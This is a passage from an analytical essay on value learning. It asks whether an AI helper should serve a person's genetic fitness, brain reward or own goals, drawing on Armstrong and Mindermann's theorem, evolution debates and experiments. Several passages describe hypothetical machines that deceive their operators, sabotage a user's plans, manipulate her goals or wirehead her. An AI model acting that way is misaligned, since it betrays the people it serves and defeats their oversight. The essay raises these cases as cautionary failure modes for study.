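By contrast, Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolution does have an objective, roughly the number of copies of a set of genes, and that humans have done extremely well by it. He estimates that their score is more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out, but there are none. He does not count childless individuals as evidence against his view, because most members of many species never reproduce.

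Tooby had made a milder version of this point to Symons decades earlier. He argued that there are far more people now than before agriculture, so their behavior can't have been too bad for their genetic fitness.

The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with large numbers of copies. A gene can therefore spread through a population even if it makes the population shrink. Suppose that everyone leaves 1.1 offspring, and that a new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbors. As the gene spreads, it also makes life harder for everyone, perhaps because carriers use up the food. Selection still favors it because carriers outreproduce the others at every stage, but once everyone carries it, each leaves only 0.88 offspring and the population shrinks. Cannell replied that groups in which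 such genes take over may die out and leave room for others. That can happen, but TekhneMakre thought that nearly all of the selection that built human brains took place within the species.

Cannell's claim also depends on what one counts. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution produced bacteria and trees as well as humans, and that these arguably make up much more of life. One of Cannell's readers suggested ranking mammal species by total body mass, which puts humans second, behind cattle. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food. Their numbers don't show that a cow in a feedlot is getting what she wants, or that the farmer is serving her interests. A species can score very high even if none of its members cares about the score or benefits from it.

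In the 2023 dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell and TekhneMakre tried to resolve their disagreement. Cannell maintained that only results matter, and it makes no difference to evolution whether someone died young or chose not to have children. TekhneMakre held that the choice matters a great deal if the question is what that person was trying to do. They are answering different questions. The results Cannell points to show that human mechanisms have worked well for human genes so far, but value learning depends on what people are trying to do.

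TekhneMakre had been willing to say that humans were misaligned with evolution's goals, but he concluded that evolution has no goals in the required sense, because it doesn't plan ahead or care about the future. He still describes a weaker relationship, which he calls being "selection-misaligned", in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a creature that pursues something else. One reader of the dialogue thought even this went too far, because selection is just what happens when things copy themselves, and nobody can be misaligned with that.

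### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the example of human evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of AI, to argue that training a machine for one thing can produce a machine that pursues another. They hold that most people don't care about genetic fitness at all, and care instead about things that used to go with it, such as love, family and children. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, they add that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like at the expense of reproduction, people have taken it. They expect that people would also give up their genomes if that brought their families longer and healthier lives.

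Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may want to pass on some of their traits. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that passing on traits is exactly what spreading one's genes is. It says that evolution doesn't distinguish between traits carried by genes and traits carried by something else, so humans are somewhat in line with evolution.

But people often want to pass on traits in ways that don't spread their genes. If the couple adopt a girl and teach her to play the violin and laugh at their jokes, they have passed on traits that matter to them, but their inclusive fitness hasn't changed. Under the reply, this counts as a success only if the target is widened from genes to traits of every kind. Turner had noticed this problem in 2022. The history of selection fits "copy these genes" and "copy this pattern, whatever it is made of" equally well, because until recently nobody could do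 one without the other. If evolution had an objective, we couldn't tell from that history which of these it was.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for not offering a theory that data could refute. The criticism is about the book's predictions for AI and doesn't carry over to the claim that people don't pursue fitness. That claim would be in doubt if men had rushed to donate sperm, or if small families in Uppsala had led to more descendants.

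### If selection has no objective

If a value learner assumes that people pursue fitness, it has to attribute the couple's contraception to bad planning. That makes some sense if selection set fitness as a target for them. Otherwise, fitness is just one of countless quantities that their behavior fails to maximize, such as their weight, and the learner would need some other reason to count low fitness as a mistake. Dennett's comparison of people to the sleeper's robot has the same problem, because it assumes that selection has a purpose that people could inherit.

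The evidence that people don't pursue fitness comes from the kibbutzim, the Efe, birth rates and the sperm banks. Evolution's lack of an objective doesn't prove it, since people can pursue goals that nothing set for them. We can also reject fitness as a target and still learn from it. A machine given an explanation of why sweetness is pleasant can predict that a toddler who has never tried mango will like it, and one given the kibbutz evidence might not suggest that two childhood friends get married.

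Soares writes that even if evolution did have a goal, and could shout that it had really wanted us to stick to our genes, we wouldn't particularly care. That seems right, so defenders of the fitness reading would gain less than they might hope by showing that evolution had a goal. They would still have to explain why a machine that the couple asked for help should pursue that goal.

A person can still adopt fitness as a goal, like any other. In another comment on Soares's essay, Alex Flint observes that people who decide they are really after one thing, such as money, often come to pursue it more and more. A man could read about inclusive fitness, find the idea inspiring and resolve to leave as many descendants as he can. Fitness would then be one of his goals, so a machine that served people's goals would have a reason to help him apply to a sperm bank, but no reason to suggest this to the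 couple.

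## Whether behavior can show which level is right

To help this man but leave the couple alone, a machine has to know that he wants as many descendants as possible and they don't. It could ask them, but if Alexander is right about self-deception, their answers may be unreliable. It could also watch what they do, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't show whether a person is pursuing fitness, brain reward or their own goals, however much of it the observer sees. If it could, the value learner could infer the level, and designers wouldn't have to choose one in advance.

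### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows how each action changes the world and what the human would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing by watching longer. It only has to split the human's policy, π, into a reward function R and a planner p for which p(R) = π.

Any reward function R can be made to fit a person's policy π by pairing it with a planner p that ignores R and always outputs π, so that p(R) = π. Nobody would accept that planner as a theory of a person, but more believable planners can also make different rewards fit the same behavior. "The couple want descendants and plan badly" and "the couple want dessert and sex, and plan well" both predict that they will take the pill tonight and order the lemon tart on Friday. As long as the two theories predict the same acts, the couple's behavior can't be evidence for one over the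 other.

A tie like this matters for preferences, because a machine promotes the reward and tries to make up for the planner's mistakes. In physics it would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the theorem, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but an engineer could use either one to launch the same satellite. In the discussion of the essay, one reader considers someone who drinks coffee but would rather not need it. Without contradicting anything the person has done so far, a machine might decide that drinking the coffee is a mistake and help them cut down, or it might decide that *not* taking heroin is a mistake, since people who try heroin tend to act as if they want it.

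Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier result to show how badly such a machine might do. Suppose it must choose between two things for the couple, and the value of each to them could be anywhere from −1 to 1. If it always picks the first, they could lose 2, the largest possible loss, because the first may be worth −1 and the second 1. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss in the same case is 1. In general, no policy can guarantee an expected loss smaller than half the largest possible loss. Caution can therefore halve the potential damage, but the machine can't do better without assuming something about what the couple want.

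A milder ambiguity remains even when the observer knows that a person plans well. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), two reward functions r and r′ lead to the same behavior in a given environment if they differ only by a term of the form

r′(s, a) − r(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Here Φ can be any function of the situation, and s′ is the situation that follows s. Suppose Φ is 10 on a ferry and 0 everywhere else, a crossing takes one step, and γ is 0.9. The extra term is then −9 for boarding and +10 for getting off. Getting off comes one step later, so its +10 is worth only +9 at the time of boarding, and the two cancel out. An observer therefore can't tell whether a commuter hates boarding and loves getting off or has no feelings about either.

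Changing the environment can settle this. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that an observer must know the best policy in several environments to determine the reward fully. If the crossing took two steps, getting off would be worth only 8.1 at boarding, so a commuter with those feelings would be more inclined to switch to the bus than one without them. But new environments don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner can make a different mistake in each one.

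Most working methods avoid the problem by assuming that people choose well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys such methods in economics and machine learning. When a choice looks random, economists usually assume that the person knew something the observer didn't. That works well for driving, where someone who leaves the highway early may well have seen a traffic jam. Researchers inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. But the same assumption rules out the possibility that the couple simply forgot a pill, because it treats every missed pill as a choice made for a reason the observer can't see.

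An observer may also be unable to detect false perceptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares an agent that misperceives its rewards with one that perceives them correctly in a different environment. Suppose a slot machine pays out on 40% of plays, and a gambler remembers a third of his losses as wins. He then remembers winning on 40% + 20% = 60% of plays, so he acts like someone with an accurate memory whose machine pays out 60% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell the two gamblers apart.

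### Why simplicity does not decide it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They show that this rule favors explanations that nobody would want a machine to use. They describe three such "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward:

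| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the couple |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always outputs their actual behavior | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do, so forgetting a pill is a success |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever they actually do, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do and always choose the worst option |

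Each of these degenerate pairs can be written by adding only a few lines of code to a program that produces the couple's behavior. Any other pair that fits must also produce that behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Measuring simplicity by running time as well as length doesn't rule them out.

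Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. In a sensible explanation, the couple love lemon tart and plan well. In another, the reward is reversed, so they hate tart, but their planner reverses it again before planning. Both explanations predict the same behavior, and the second one's program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of the price someone would pay for chocolate comes from bias and how much from liking it. Records of what people paid don't show this split, and people's judgments about what is rational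 vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person.

This argument is less secure than the others, and its conclusion is offered as a conjecture. An explanation can contain extra information and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. The laws of physics, together with the universe's starting conditions, may be the shortest way to produce its history, even though the laws also cover things that never happened. If the same were true of a sensible explanation of the couple, it would be only slightly shorter than the degenerate ones, and the difference between it and its own reversal would be even smaller. The shortest program for a person's behavior also seems more likely to describe something like neurons, with no part labeled "reward", so somebody would still have to decide which parts were the person's wants.

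Using evolution as an independent source of knowledge about the planner requires an assumption about human goals. In principle, researchers could treat a bias as the best use of limited thinking in the environments where it evolved. Taking a second helping of tart would then be a good decision for a forager who might not find sugar again for weeks. Armstrong and Mindermann say this seems extremely hard in practice and assumes that human goals roughly match evolution's. A decision can be the best only with respect to some goal, so researchers who use ancestral fitness as that goal have already chosen the fitness level. Evolutionary history can still help with narrower questions, such as how much people can remember, because the answers depend less on what people want.

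### Taking away the food

The theorem allows any planner, but an observer who assumes a particular kind of planner can distinguish between the levels with a well-chosen experiment. The hungry and thirsty agents of Singh and colleagues illustrate this well because we know both what raises their fitness and what gives them reward.

In the original grid, the best policy for fitness is nearly the same as the best policy for reward, because even an agent that cared only about eating would have to keep drinking. So watching an agent for longer would not show which of the two it was pursuing. Singh and colleagues show one agent's learned policy, which takes it up and down the corridor between food and water. Its moves elsewhere are mostly random, because it seldom visits those squares and has learned little about them.

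Suppose an experimenter removes all the food and gives the agent time to discover this. The agent's fitness is then zero whatever it does, but drinking still brings it 0.04 more reward for every step without thirst. Singh and colleagues did not run this test, and the probabilities below are only an illustration.

To turn the agent's movements into evidence, the observer has to assume a planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

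P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a, the sum runs over all the available actions, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. The agent has six actions: moving in four directions, eating and drinking. If it is pursuing fitness, all six are equally useless, and it takes each with probability 1/6. If it is pursuing its evolved reward, suppose that each action the observer sees had a probability of 0.6. (This happens if that action's term in the formula is 7.5 times as large as each of the other five, since 7.5/12.5 = 0.6.)

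Each action is then 0.6 ÷ (1/6) = 3.6 times as likely if the agent is pursuing reward rather than fitness. After ten actions the ratio is 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000 to 1. An observer who initially thought fitness 1,000 times as likely as reward would now think reward about 366 times as likely as fitness.

This inference fails if we assume a different planner. Suppose the agent wants fitness, but its planner chooses actions that would have raised fitness when there was food. This outdated planner still sends the agent to the water, and it can give each observed action the same probability of 0.6. The ratio is then 1 for each action, so the combined ratio stays at 1 however many actions we observe.

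For example, an observer might initially assign a probability of 50% to reward, 49% to fitness with a sound planner and 1% to fitness with the outdated planner. After ten actions, the sound planner's probability is close to zero and the outdated planner's is about 2%, where it will stay however many more actions the observer sees.

Most scientists would dismiss the outdated planner because it adds nothing to the predictions they could make from the evolved reward. That is a good reason, but it is a judgment about what planners are like that doesn't come from the agent's movements. In this case we can check the judgment because the programmers know which reward function they gave the agent. So there can be a fact about what an agent gets reward from, even though the theorem means that someone who only watches the agent needs an assumption to find it out.

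### Moving the water

Removing the food separates fitness from reward, but not reward from what the agent has learned to value. The reward function contains no locations, and the agent's knowledge of where to find food and water is in its value function. Suppose the experimenter puts the food back, waits until the agent has learned where things are, and then moves the water to another corner.

When the agent gets thirsty, it goes to the old corner and tries to drink. Say that it puts the value of drinking there at 2, and that its learning rate, α, is 0.1. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.99. A failed drink leaves the agent in the same place, still hungry and thirsty, with a reward of −0.05, so its new estimate is

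0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−0.05 + 0.99 × 2) = 1.993

The estimate has hardly changed. Walking into the wall also leaves the agent where it is, and before the water moved, the agent would have valued that at −0.05 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.93. So, apart from its occasional random moves, the agent would try to drink about ten times before its estimate for drinking fell even to that of walking into the wall. Eventually its estimates fall far enough that it searches elsewhere, and once it finds the water, it learns to go there instead.

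The first visits show what the agent had learned to value, and its later behavior shows what it gets reward from. An observer who stopped watching early would conclude that the agent liked the old corner, and a helpful machine might bring it back there. A machine given the reward function would lead it to the water. As before, a different planner could explain the same behavior. The agent might love the old corner for its own sake and have a planner that forgets the way there after a few visits. The test also doesn't help separate fitness from reward, since an agent that wanted only to eat would need the water too.

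Unlike the swimmer who kept swimming after the grandfather's ice cream stopped, the agent returns to the old corner only because it hasn't yet learned that the reward there is gone. Its visits may still look like a goal of its own, so a test that separates reward from a person's own goals has to make sure the person knows what has changed.

### The same tests on animals and people

Contraception is the human equivalent of removing the food. It cuts the link between sex and descendants, but people still have sex. This is better evidence than the grid could provide in one respect, because people know what contraceptives do. But no experimenter controls the rest of their lives, so they may have other reasons for their behavior.

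Experiments that change how much an outcome is worth to an animal come closest to showing which goal its behavior pursues. The salt-lever experiment is one example, and *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a similar result with tastes. Rats first learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they later lacked sodium, they sought out and drank liquid with that taste, even though it contained no salt.

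Habits can produce the opposite result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes many experiments in which animals learned to work for an outcome, such as food, that researchers then made unattractive. The animals responded to the change after moderate training, but kept working as before if they had been trained for much longer. A value learner that observed only the overtrained animals would infer that they still wanted the food.

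It is less clear that training alone does this to people. In one study, people pressed keys to earn M&M's and Fritos, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a 2018 paper that reports five failed attempts to create habits, this was the only kind of experiment to have shown that long training could create them in healthy people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if researchers don't make an outcome unattractive enough, people may keep working for it because they still want it, and the researchers will mistake this for habit. To tell whether a key press is a successful choice or a mistake, the experimenter has to know what the person wants at that moment.

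Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, changed people's goals instead of the outcomes. In earlier experiments, people had to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option always fitted their goal, much as fitness and reward coincide in the original grid. Frömer and her coauthors sometimes asked people to choose the worst option. In three behavioral studies and one with brain scans, choices and brain activity followed the current goal more closely than they followed reward. Separate brain signals tracked expected reward.

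This is good evidence that a goal can steer behavior away from the most rewarding option. But the goal came from the experimenters and applied only to the task. Someone who thinks people pursue reward could answer that the participants found it rewarding to do as the experimenters asked.

### What brain data add

Looking inside an agent can distinguish between explanations that fit its behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may call because she wants the money and is relying on the odds. Or she may call because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand. In this situation one reward function is the exact negative of the other,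 yet both lead to the same call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But reading the code helps only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no variable names, so researchers have to work out what each signal represents.

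*Testing models at the neural level* (Williams, Burke and colleagues, 2021) used brain scans to compare theories of how people choose between lotteries. These included prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give losses more weight than gains, and a theory in which people weigh a lottery's average payoff against how spread out and lopsided its payoffs are. The two theories predicted the same choice 87% of the time, even though the researchers designed the lotteries to tell them apart. Prospect theory fitted people's choices best overall. It also best explained activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, and in part of the parietal cortex, but the other theory did better in two frontal regions. This split is some evidence against the idea that the brain contains a single reward function that a machine could read.

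Brain data may also help separate what someone values from mistakes in acting on it. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* finds that the values neurons represent sometimes differ from the values that choices imply. One reason is that other processes can affect a choice after the neurons have compared the options. If something like this happened when the couple took a second helping of tart, brain data would give a machine some evidence that they had valued stopping more.

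It is not always clear, though, that a signal represents value. Researchers often interpret activity in the striatum as showing how much a person values each option. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that this activity followed whichever comparison strategy best explained the person's choices. Some people seemed to value each option as a whole, while others seemed to compare options feature by feature.

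Brain data are least useful for testing claims about fitness. If researchers never find anything in the brain that represents a person's inclusive fitness, that will be evidence against the claim that people try to raise it, but not against Alexander's claim that human appetites exist because they once raised it. The data are more useful for separating reward from a person's own goals, as in the experiment by Frömer and colleagues, though finding both kinds of signal doesn't establish which one a machine should serve.

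### What people's own reports add

The couple can tell a machine things that their choices don't show, such as whether they never want a child or just don't want one this year. But Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that a machine could treat everything people say and write as more behavior to predict. It could note that the couple produce certain words when the subject of children comes up, just as a voter might note a dishonest politician's promises without believing them. It would learn from a psychology textbook only that its author writes such sentences. To learn about preferences from the textbook, the machine would already need some idea of what a preference is.

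Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which designers label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the machine uses them to make sense of the rest of human writing. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are so entangled in the brain that a few examples can't separate them. In both scenarios the designers have to supply the labels, because observation can't. These labels are normative assumptions, but *normative assumptions need not be complex* holds that such assumptions can be simple.

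One of Armstrong's readers suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People tend to discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. Suppose the couple take a second helping on Friday and disapprove of it on Saturday. If their underlying preferences have not changed, a bias must have affected either the choice or the later judgment. This comparison could be a good way to find mistakes the couple would admit. But it doesn't explain why the machine should be designed to favor Saturday's judgment over Friday's choice. Someone who thinks people really pursue sweetness could say that guilt distorted the judgment.

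What people report can also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order affected how people assessed their own values. The couple might sound more eager to have a child if an interviewer asks about their nieces before asking about their rent.

Reports are still the most direct evidence about a person's own goals, which include the reasons the person would give. How much they count depends on an assumption, as it does with the drinking in the grid. If people mostly know and say what they want, the couple's statement that they don't want a child is strong evidence against the fitness reading. If Alexander is right, someone pursuing fitness might sincerely say the same thing, so the statement is hardly evidence at all.

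### Which objects have preferences

These tests all assume that the observer knows whose preferences to look for. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without that assumption. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of a finite number of states, with a rule that turns the present state of the whole collection into the next one. He calls any finite set of cells, together with their states at one time step, a structure. He then asks how likely it is that a structure, str, at time step i has a particular utility function u, which gives a number to each possible history of the world. He answers with Bayes' theorem:

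P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

P(u) is how plausible the utility function is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests giving simpler functions a higher P(u). P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximize u would have chosen that structure. This probability is low if many other structures would serve u equally well. For instance, nearly everything increases entropy, so the fact that a campfire does is little evidence that it wants to.

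The structure's welfare in a history h is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

U = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. He acknowledges that nobody could compute this total, even for a simulated world.

His method does not exclude genes. A gene in one person's body is a finite set of the automaton's cells, so it is a structure. The cells don't have to be next to each other, so all the copies of a gene that exist at one moment also form a structure. A lineage from grandparents to grandchildren is not a single structure, because a structure exists at only one time step, but each momentary slice of the lineage is one. The couple is also a structure, as is an arbitrary collection of objects such as their left shoes.

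Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to get mostly constant utility functions, which rate all histories equally and so don't affect decisions. That may resolve the case of the shoes, but genes are harder. Someone who wanted as many copies of a DNA sequence as possible might well choose to put one in a human body. The preference for simple utility functions makes this goal less probable, because describing it requires spelling out the sequence, but doesn't rule it out, and a body contains a great many genes.

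The planner problem arises again with P(str@i | u), because this probability depends on how well the imagined agent chooses. Suppose that having descendants and carrying out the couple's own plans are initially equally plausible goals. An agent who wanted descendants might choose a couple with contraceptives in the bathroom once in 1,000 times, while one who wanted the couple's plans to succeed might choose them once in 50. That would make the couple's own plans 20 times as likely to be the goal. But if the agent who wanted descendants resembled natural selection and couldn't foresee contraceptives, someone could argue for raising 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, which would make the two goals equally likely again.

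Oesterheld accepts that a physical object contains no "true intentions" for the formula to discover. To give the probabilities a meaning, he equates an object's goal with the goal of a hypothetical entity that chose it, and refers to Dennett for comparison. This entity doesn't have to be whatever actually produced the object, so the definition doesn't imply that the robot's goals are really the sleeper's. A robot that is repairing a dam is a good choice for someone who wants the dam, no matter who built the robot.

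The pseudonymous essayist niplav (2023) points out that if behavior is the only test of preferences, every physical system has them, and any system in equilibrium seems to have satisfied its own. Evolution might then be enough like an agent to have preferences too, but niplav doubts that this would oblige anyone to spend resources on copying DNA.

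## What should decide which level a value learner serves

If every system in equilibrium has preferences, a helper needs some further reason to promote one set and ignore the rest, and observation can't supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of a problem raised by the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. A complete record of the couple's evenings is such a description, so it can't by itself justify telling a machine to promote their fitness, their brain reward or their own goals.

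### Prediction

If a designer chooses the level that best predicts what people do, the choice will depend on which behavior is being predicted. Fitness helps to predict that a toddler will like mango, the brain's response to low sodium predicts what a patient will crave, and a couple's plans predict which week in June they will be away.

Predicting people is also different from helping them. A doctor can predict a smoker's next cigarette from the nicotine in his blood, but that doesn't mean she should keep his nicotine level up. Sotala separates the two by asking first whether a definition of human values is correct, and then whether it helps anyone build a value learner. Success at predicting how typical people behave counts toward the definition's correctness.

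### The authority of a designer

The maker of a machine can usually say what it is for, so one might think that people should defer to natural selection, which produced them. AI designers seem to rely on a similar principle when they want their machines to do what the designers intended. It therefore looks inconsistent for those designers to use contraceptives without a second thought, since contraceptives prevent the reproduction that natural selection favors.

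They can defend the difference. The people who build and use a machine have to live with what it does, whereas natural selection has nothing at stake when a couple stay childless. People have a claim on the machine because it affects their interests, not because they made it. If a hospital bought a machine from a company that later went bankrupt, the patients would still have a claim to good treatment, and the company's intentions would hardly matter. Likewise, the designers of a value learner have to choose a level, but writing the code doesn't entitle them to decide the purpose of the couple's lives.

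### Welfare

A helper might instead aim at whatever makes a person's life go well. Fitness does badly by this standard, since people with many descendants can be miserable. Brain reward does better, because pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes. It also covers people who can't make plans. A newborn has no plans, and a man with advanced dementia may have forgotten his, but both can feel warm, well fed and free of pain.

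For people who do have plans, pleasant experience is not enough. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use what it saves to improve the operator's life. Either way it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it. The operator's experiences are better in the second case, but most people would not want that if they knew the truth. Even if the operator is better off and only the friend is worse off, the machine didn't give the help the operator asked for.

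People also knowingly choose things that are bad for them. A woman who gives her sister a kidney accepts pain and some risk to her health, and a machine that put her welfare first would try to cancel the operation. Concern for her welfare is a good reason to make sure she understands the risks, but not to overrule her.

### Endorsement

Soares's remark about contraceptives suggests another test, which is to explain the three levels to people and ask which one they want a helper to serve. The couple's indifference to what natural selection "intended" is weak evidence about what they are pursuing, but a much stronger reason not to serve their fitness, because they are the ones asking for help and they understood the offer and turned it down.

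The test doesn't always lead to the same level. A patient in a dentist's chair wants the pain signal blocked and doesn't mind how. A convinced hedonist may want as much pleasure as possible, and a man inspired by inclusive fitness may want hundreds of descendants. In these cases a machine should promote reward or fitness, but only because the person has made it a goal.

One could object that the test favors personal goals, because people consult their own goals when they decide what to endorse. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy offers an answer in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research program for a mathematical theory of agents. She argues that calling an AI "good" or "safe" makes sense only if we treat ourselves as having values and choosing by them. Someone who proposes fitness as the target must also appeal to values that people already have, because anyone who judges the proposal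 will judge it by their own.

A more serious problem is that persuasion can lead people to endorse nearly anything. A cult member, for example, endorses giving away her savings. A value learner should therefore consider how she came to this view and what she would say if she knew more, though it could easily get either wrong.

### A plan for the next ten years

Irene is 31 and works in a library. She has a partner, a sister with two small children, and a 68-year-old mother who is starting to lose her memory. She asks a value learner to help her plan the next ten years. She would like to retrain as a midwife, probably have one child, and look after her mother at home for as long as she can.

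A competent machine that served Irene's inclusive fitness would tell her to start having children now and to have as many as she could raise successfully. It might also suggest that she donate eggs, so that other people would raise more of her children. It would send her sister money whenever that raised Irene's inclusive fitness more than spending it on Irene's own children. Midwifery would matter only for its pay and hours. Irene's mother will have no more children, so the plan would include caring for her only while she could still mind her grandchildren. If Irene objected, the machine would have a reason to present the plan better but not to change it. It might pretend to help with her application while making sure it failed.

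A plan that served her brain reward would start out appealing, with more sleep, regular evenings with friends and a sunnier apartment. It would probably drop midwifery because of the exams and night shifts, unless delivering babies was rewarding enough to make up for them. Once her mother stopped recognizing her, visits would become painful, and the machine could spare Irene that pain by discouraging them and sending her cheerful reports, true or not. With enough skill and ten years, it would end up stimulating her reward circuits directly.

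Designers could forbid that, but Soares argues that such patches don't solve the problem. He discusses a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard for a machine that learns to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, then tries to produce as much of it as possible. Soares points out that it could do this best by building huge numbers of animatronic figures that look happy, a flaw that Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designers require real people, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can look for the nearest method they haven't forbidden, because it is still maximizing the same quantity.

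A machine that served Irene's own goals would start by asking whether she wants to deliver babies or mainly to leave the library, and whether she would still want a child if it delayed her training by two years. It would tell her how fertility declines with age, look for part-time courses, and help her and her sister work out who could be with their mother on which days. Sotala also wants such machines to warn people when they are about to do something they will predictably regret. In Irene's case, that might be promising her mother that she will never have to move to a nursing home.

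### Making the goals easier to meet

Over ten years, the machine could also change what Irene wants. Suppose becoming a midwife is worth 10 to her, staying in the library is worth 0, and the best honest plan gives her a 40% chance of qualifying. The machine could instead send her articles about exhausted midwives, with a 95% chance that she ends up content in the library and values staying there at 10. If it scores plans by the goals she will have at the end, helping her qualify is worth 4 and changing her mind is worth 9.5, but if it uses the goals she has now, changing her mind is worth 0.

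Soares warns of this danger and explains that designers can't simply forbid the machine to influence its operator, because any question it asks will have some influence. For example, asking Irene whether she really wants to deliver babies may make her doubt it.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as overriding people's preferences, which a machine does when it pushes them into situations where their behavior serves their reward function very badly. This would cover a machine that sends a compulsive gambler to a casino. But to apply the definition, the machine must first know the gambler's reward function, and the definition doesn't cover cases where the reward function itself changes.

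Kosoy would have the machine serve only the goals Irene had before it began to influence her, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. This could leave it working toward outdated goals. However, Kosoy treats a person as something like a program that determines how she would respond to events that haven't happened yet. Irene today might already be someone who would want to work less after having a child, and the machine could take that into account. It would still need a way to distinguish changes she would welcome from those that result from clever pressure.

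### How existing proposals choose a level

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designers choose the level when they decide what the human's reward function represents. The robot can be unsure what the human wants, but it takes the designers' choice of level as given. If they took the reward to be fitness, the robot would treat Irene's application to study midwifery as reliable evidence of how to spread her genes.

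Soares's "model of the operator" would come with explicit rules for extracting preferences from it, but the machine must still be able to identify the operator when its model of the world changes. He compares this to a machine built to make diamond, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any carbon atoms in its model, and so have no basis for ranking outcomes. A machine might likewise model Irene first as someone with wishes and later as a collection of cells. Its rules for extracting her preferences could then fail, or apply to a reward circuit instead.

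In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explicitly chooses a level, locating preferences in people's mental models. Someone going to a movie may picture going with a friend and going alone, and judge the first to be better, without considering the rest of the universe. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. Treating partial preferences as the building blocks of what people want is a normative assumption, and it gets around the theorem by using what happens in a person's head as well as what they do. It also excludes fitness for almost everyone, since few people picture two futures and prefer the one with more copies of their genes.

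Armstrong's machine would collect many partial preferences, partly by asking short hypothetical questions, and combine them into a utility function. By default, it would weight preferences about the world by their strength and add them up. It would be more cautious with preferences about what kind of person to be, combining them so that none lost too much. Preferences about preferences could change the weights. Suppose Irene's wish to be a midwife has a weight of 5, her dread of exams 4 and her liking for regular hours 2. The total for retraining is 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, so the machine would advise against it. If she also wants fear to influence her less, and that wish halves the weight of her dread, the total becomes 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and the machine would help her apply.

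Armstrong aims for an adequate rather than ideal result, because people's preferences conflict and can depend on the order in which they learn things. He has also suggested that a machine might subtly steer people toward accepting its result, since they tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they truly want. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the machine less. That seems right. A machine that steered Irene would also ignore her verdict on what she wants, which is the best check on whether it has understood her.

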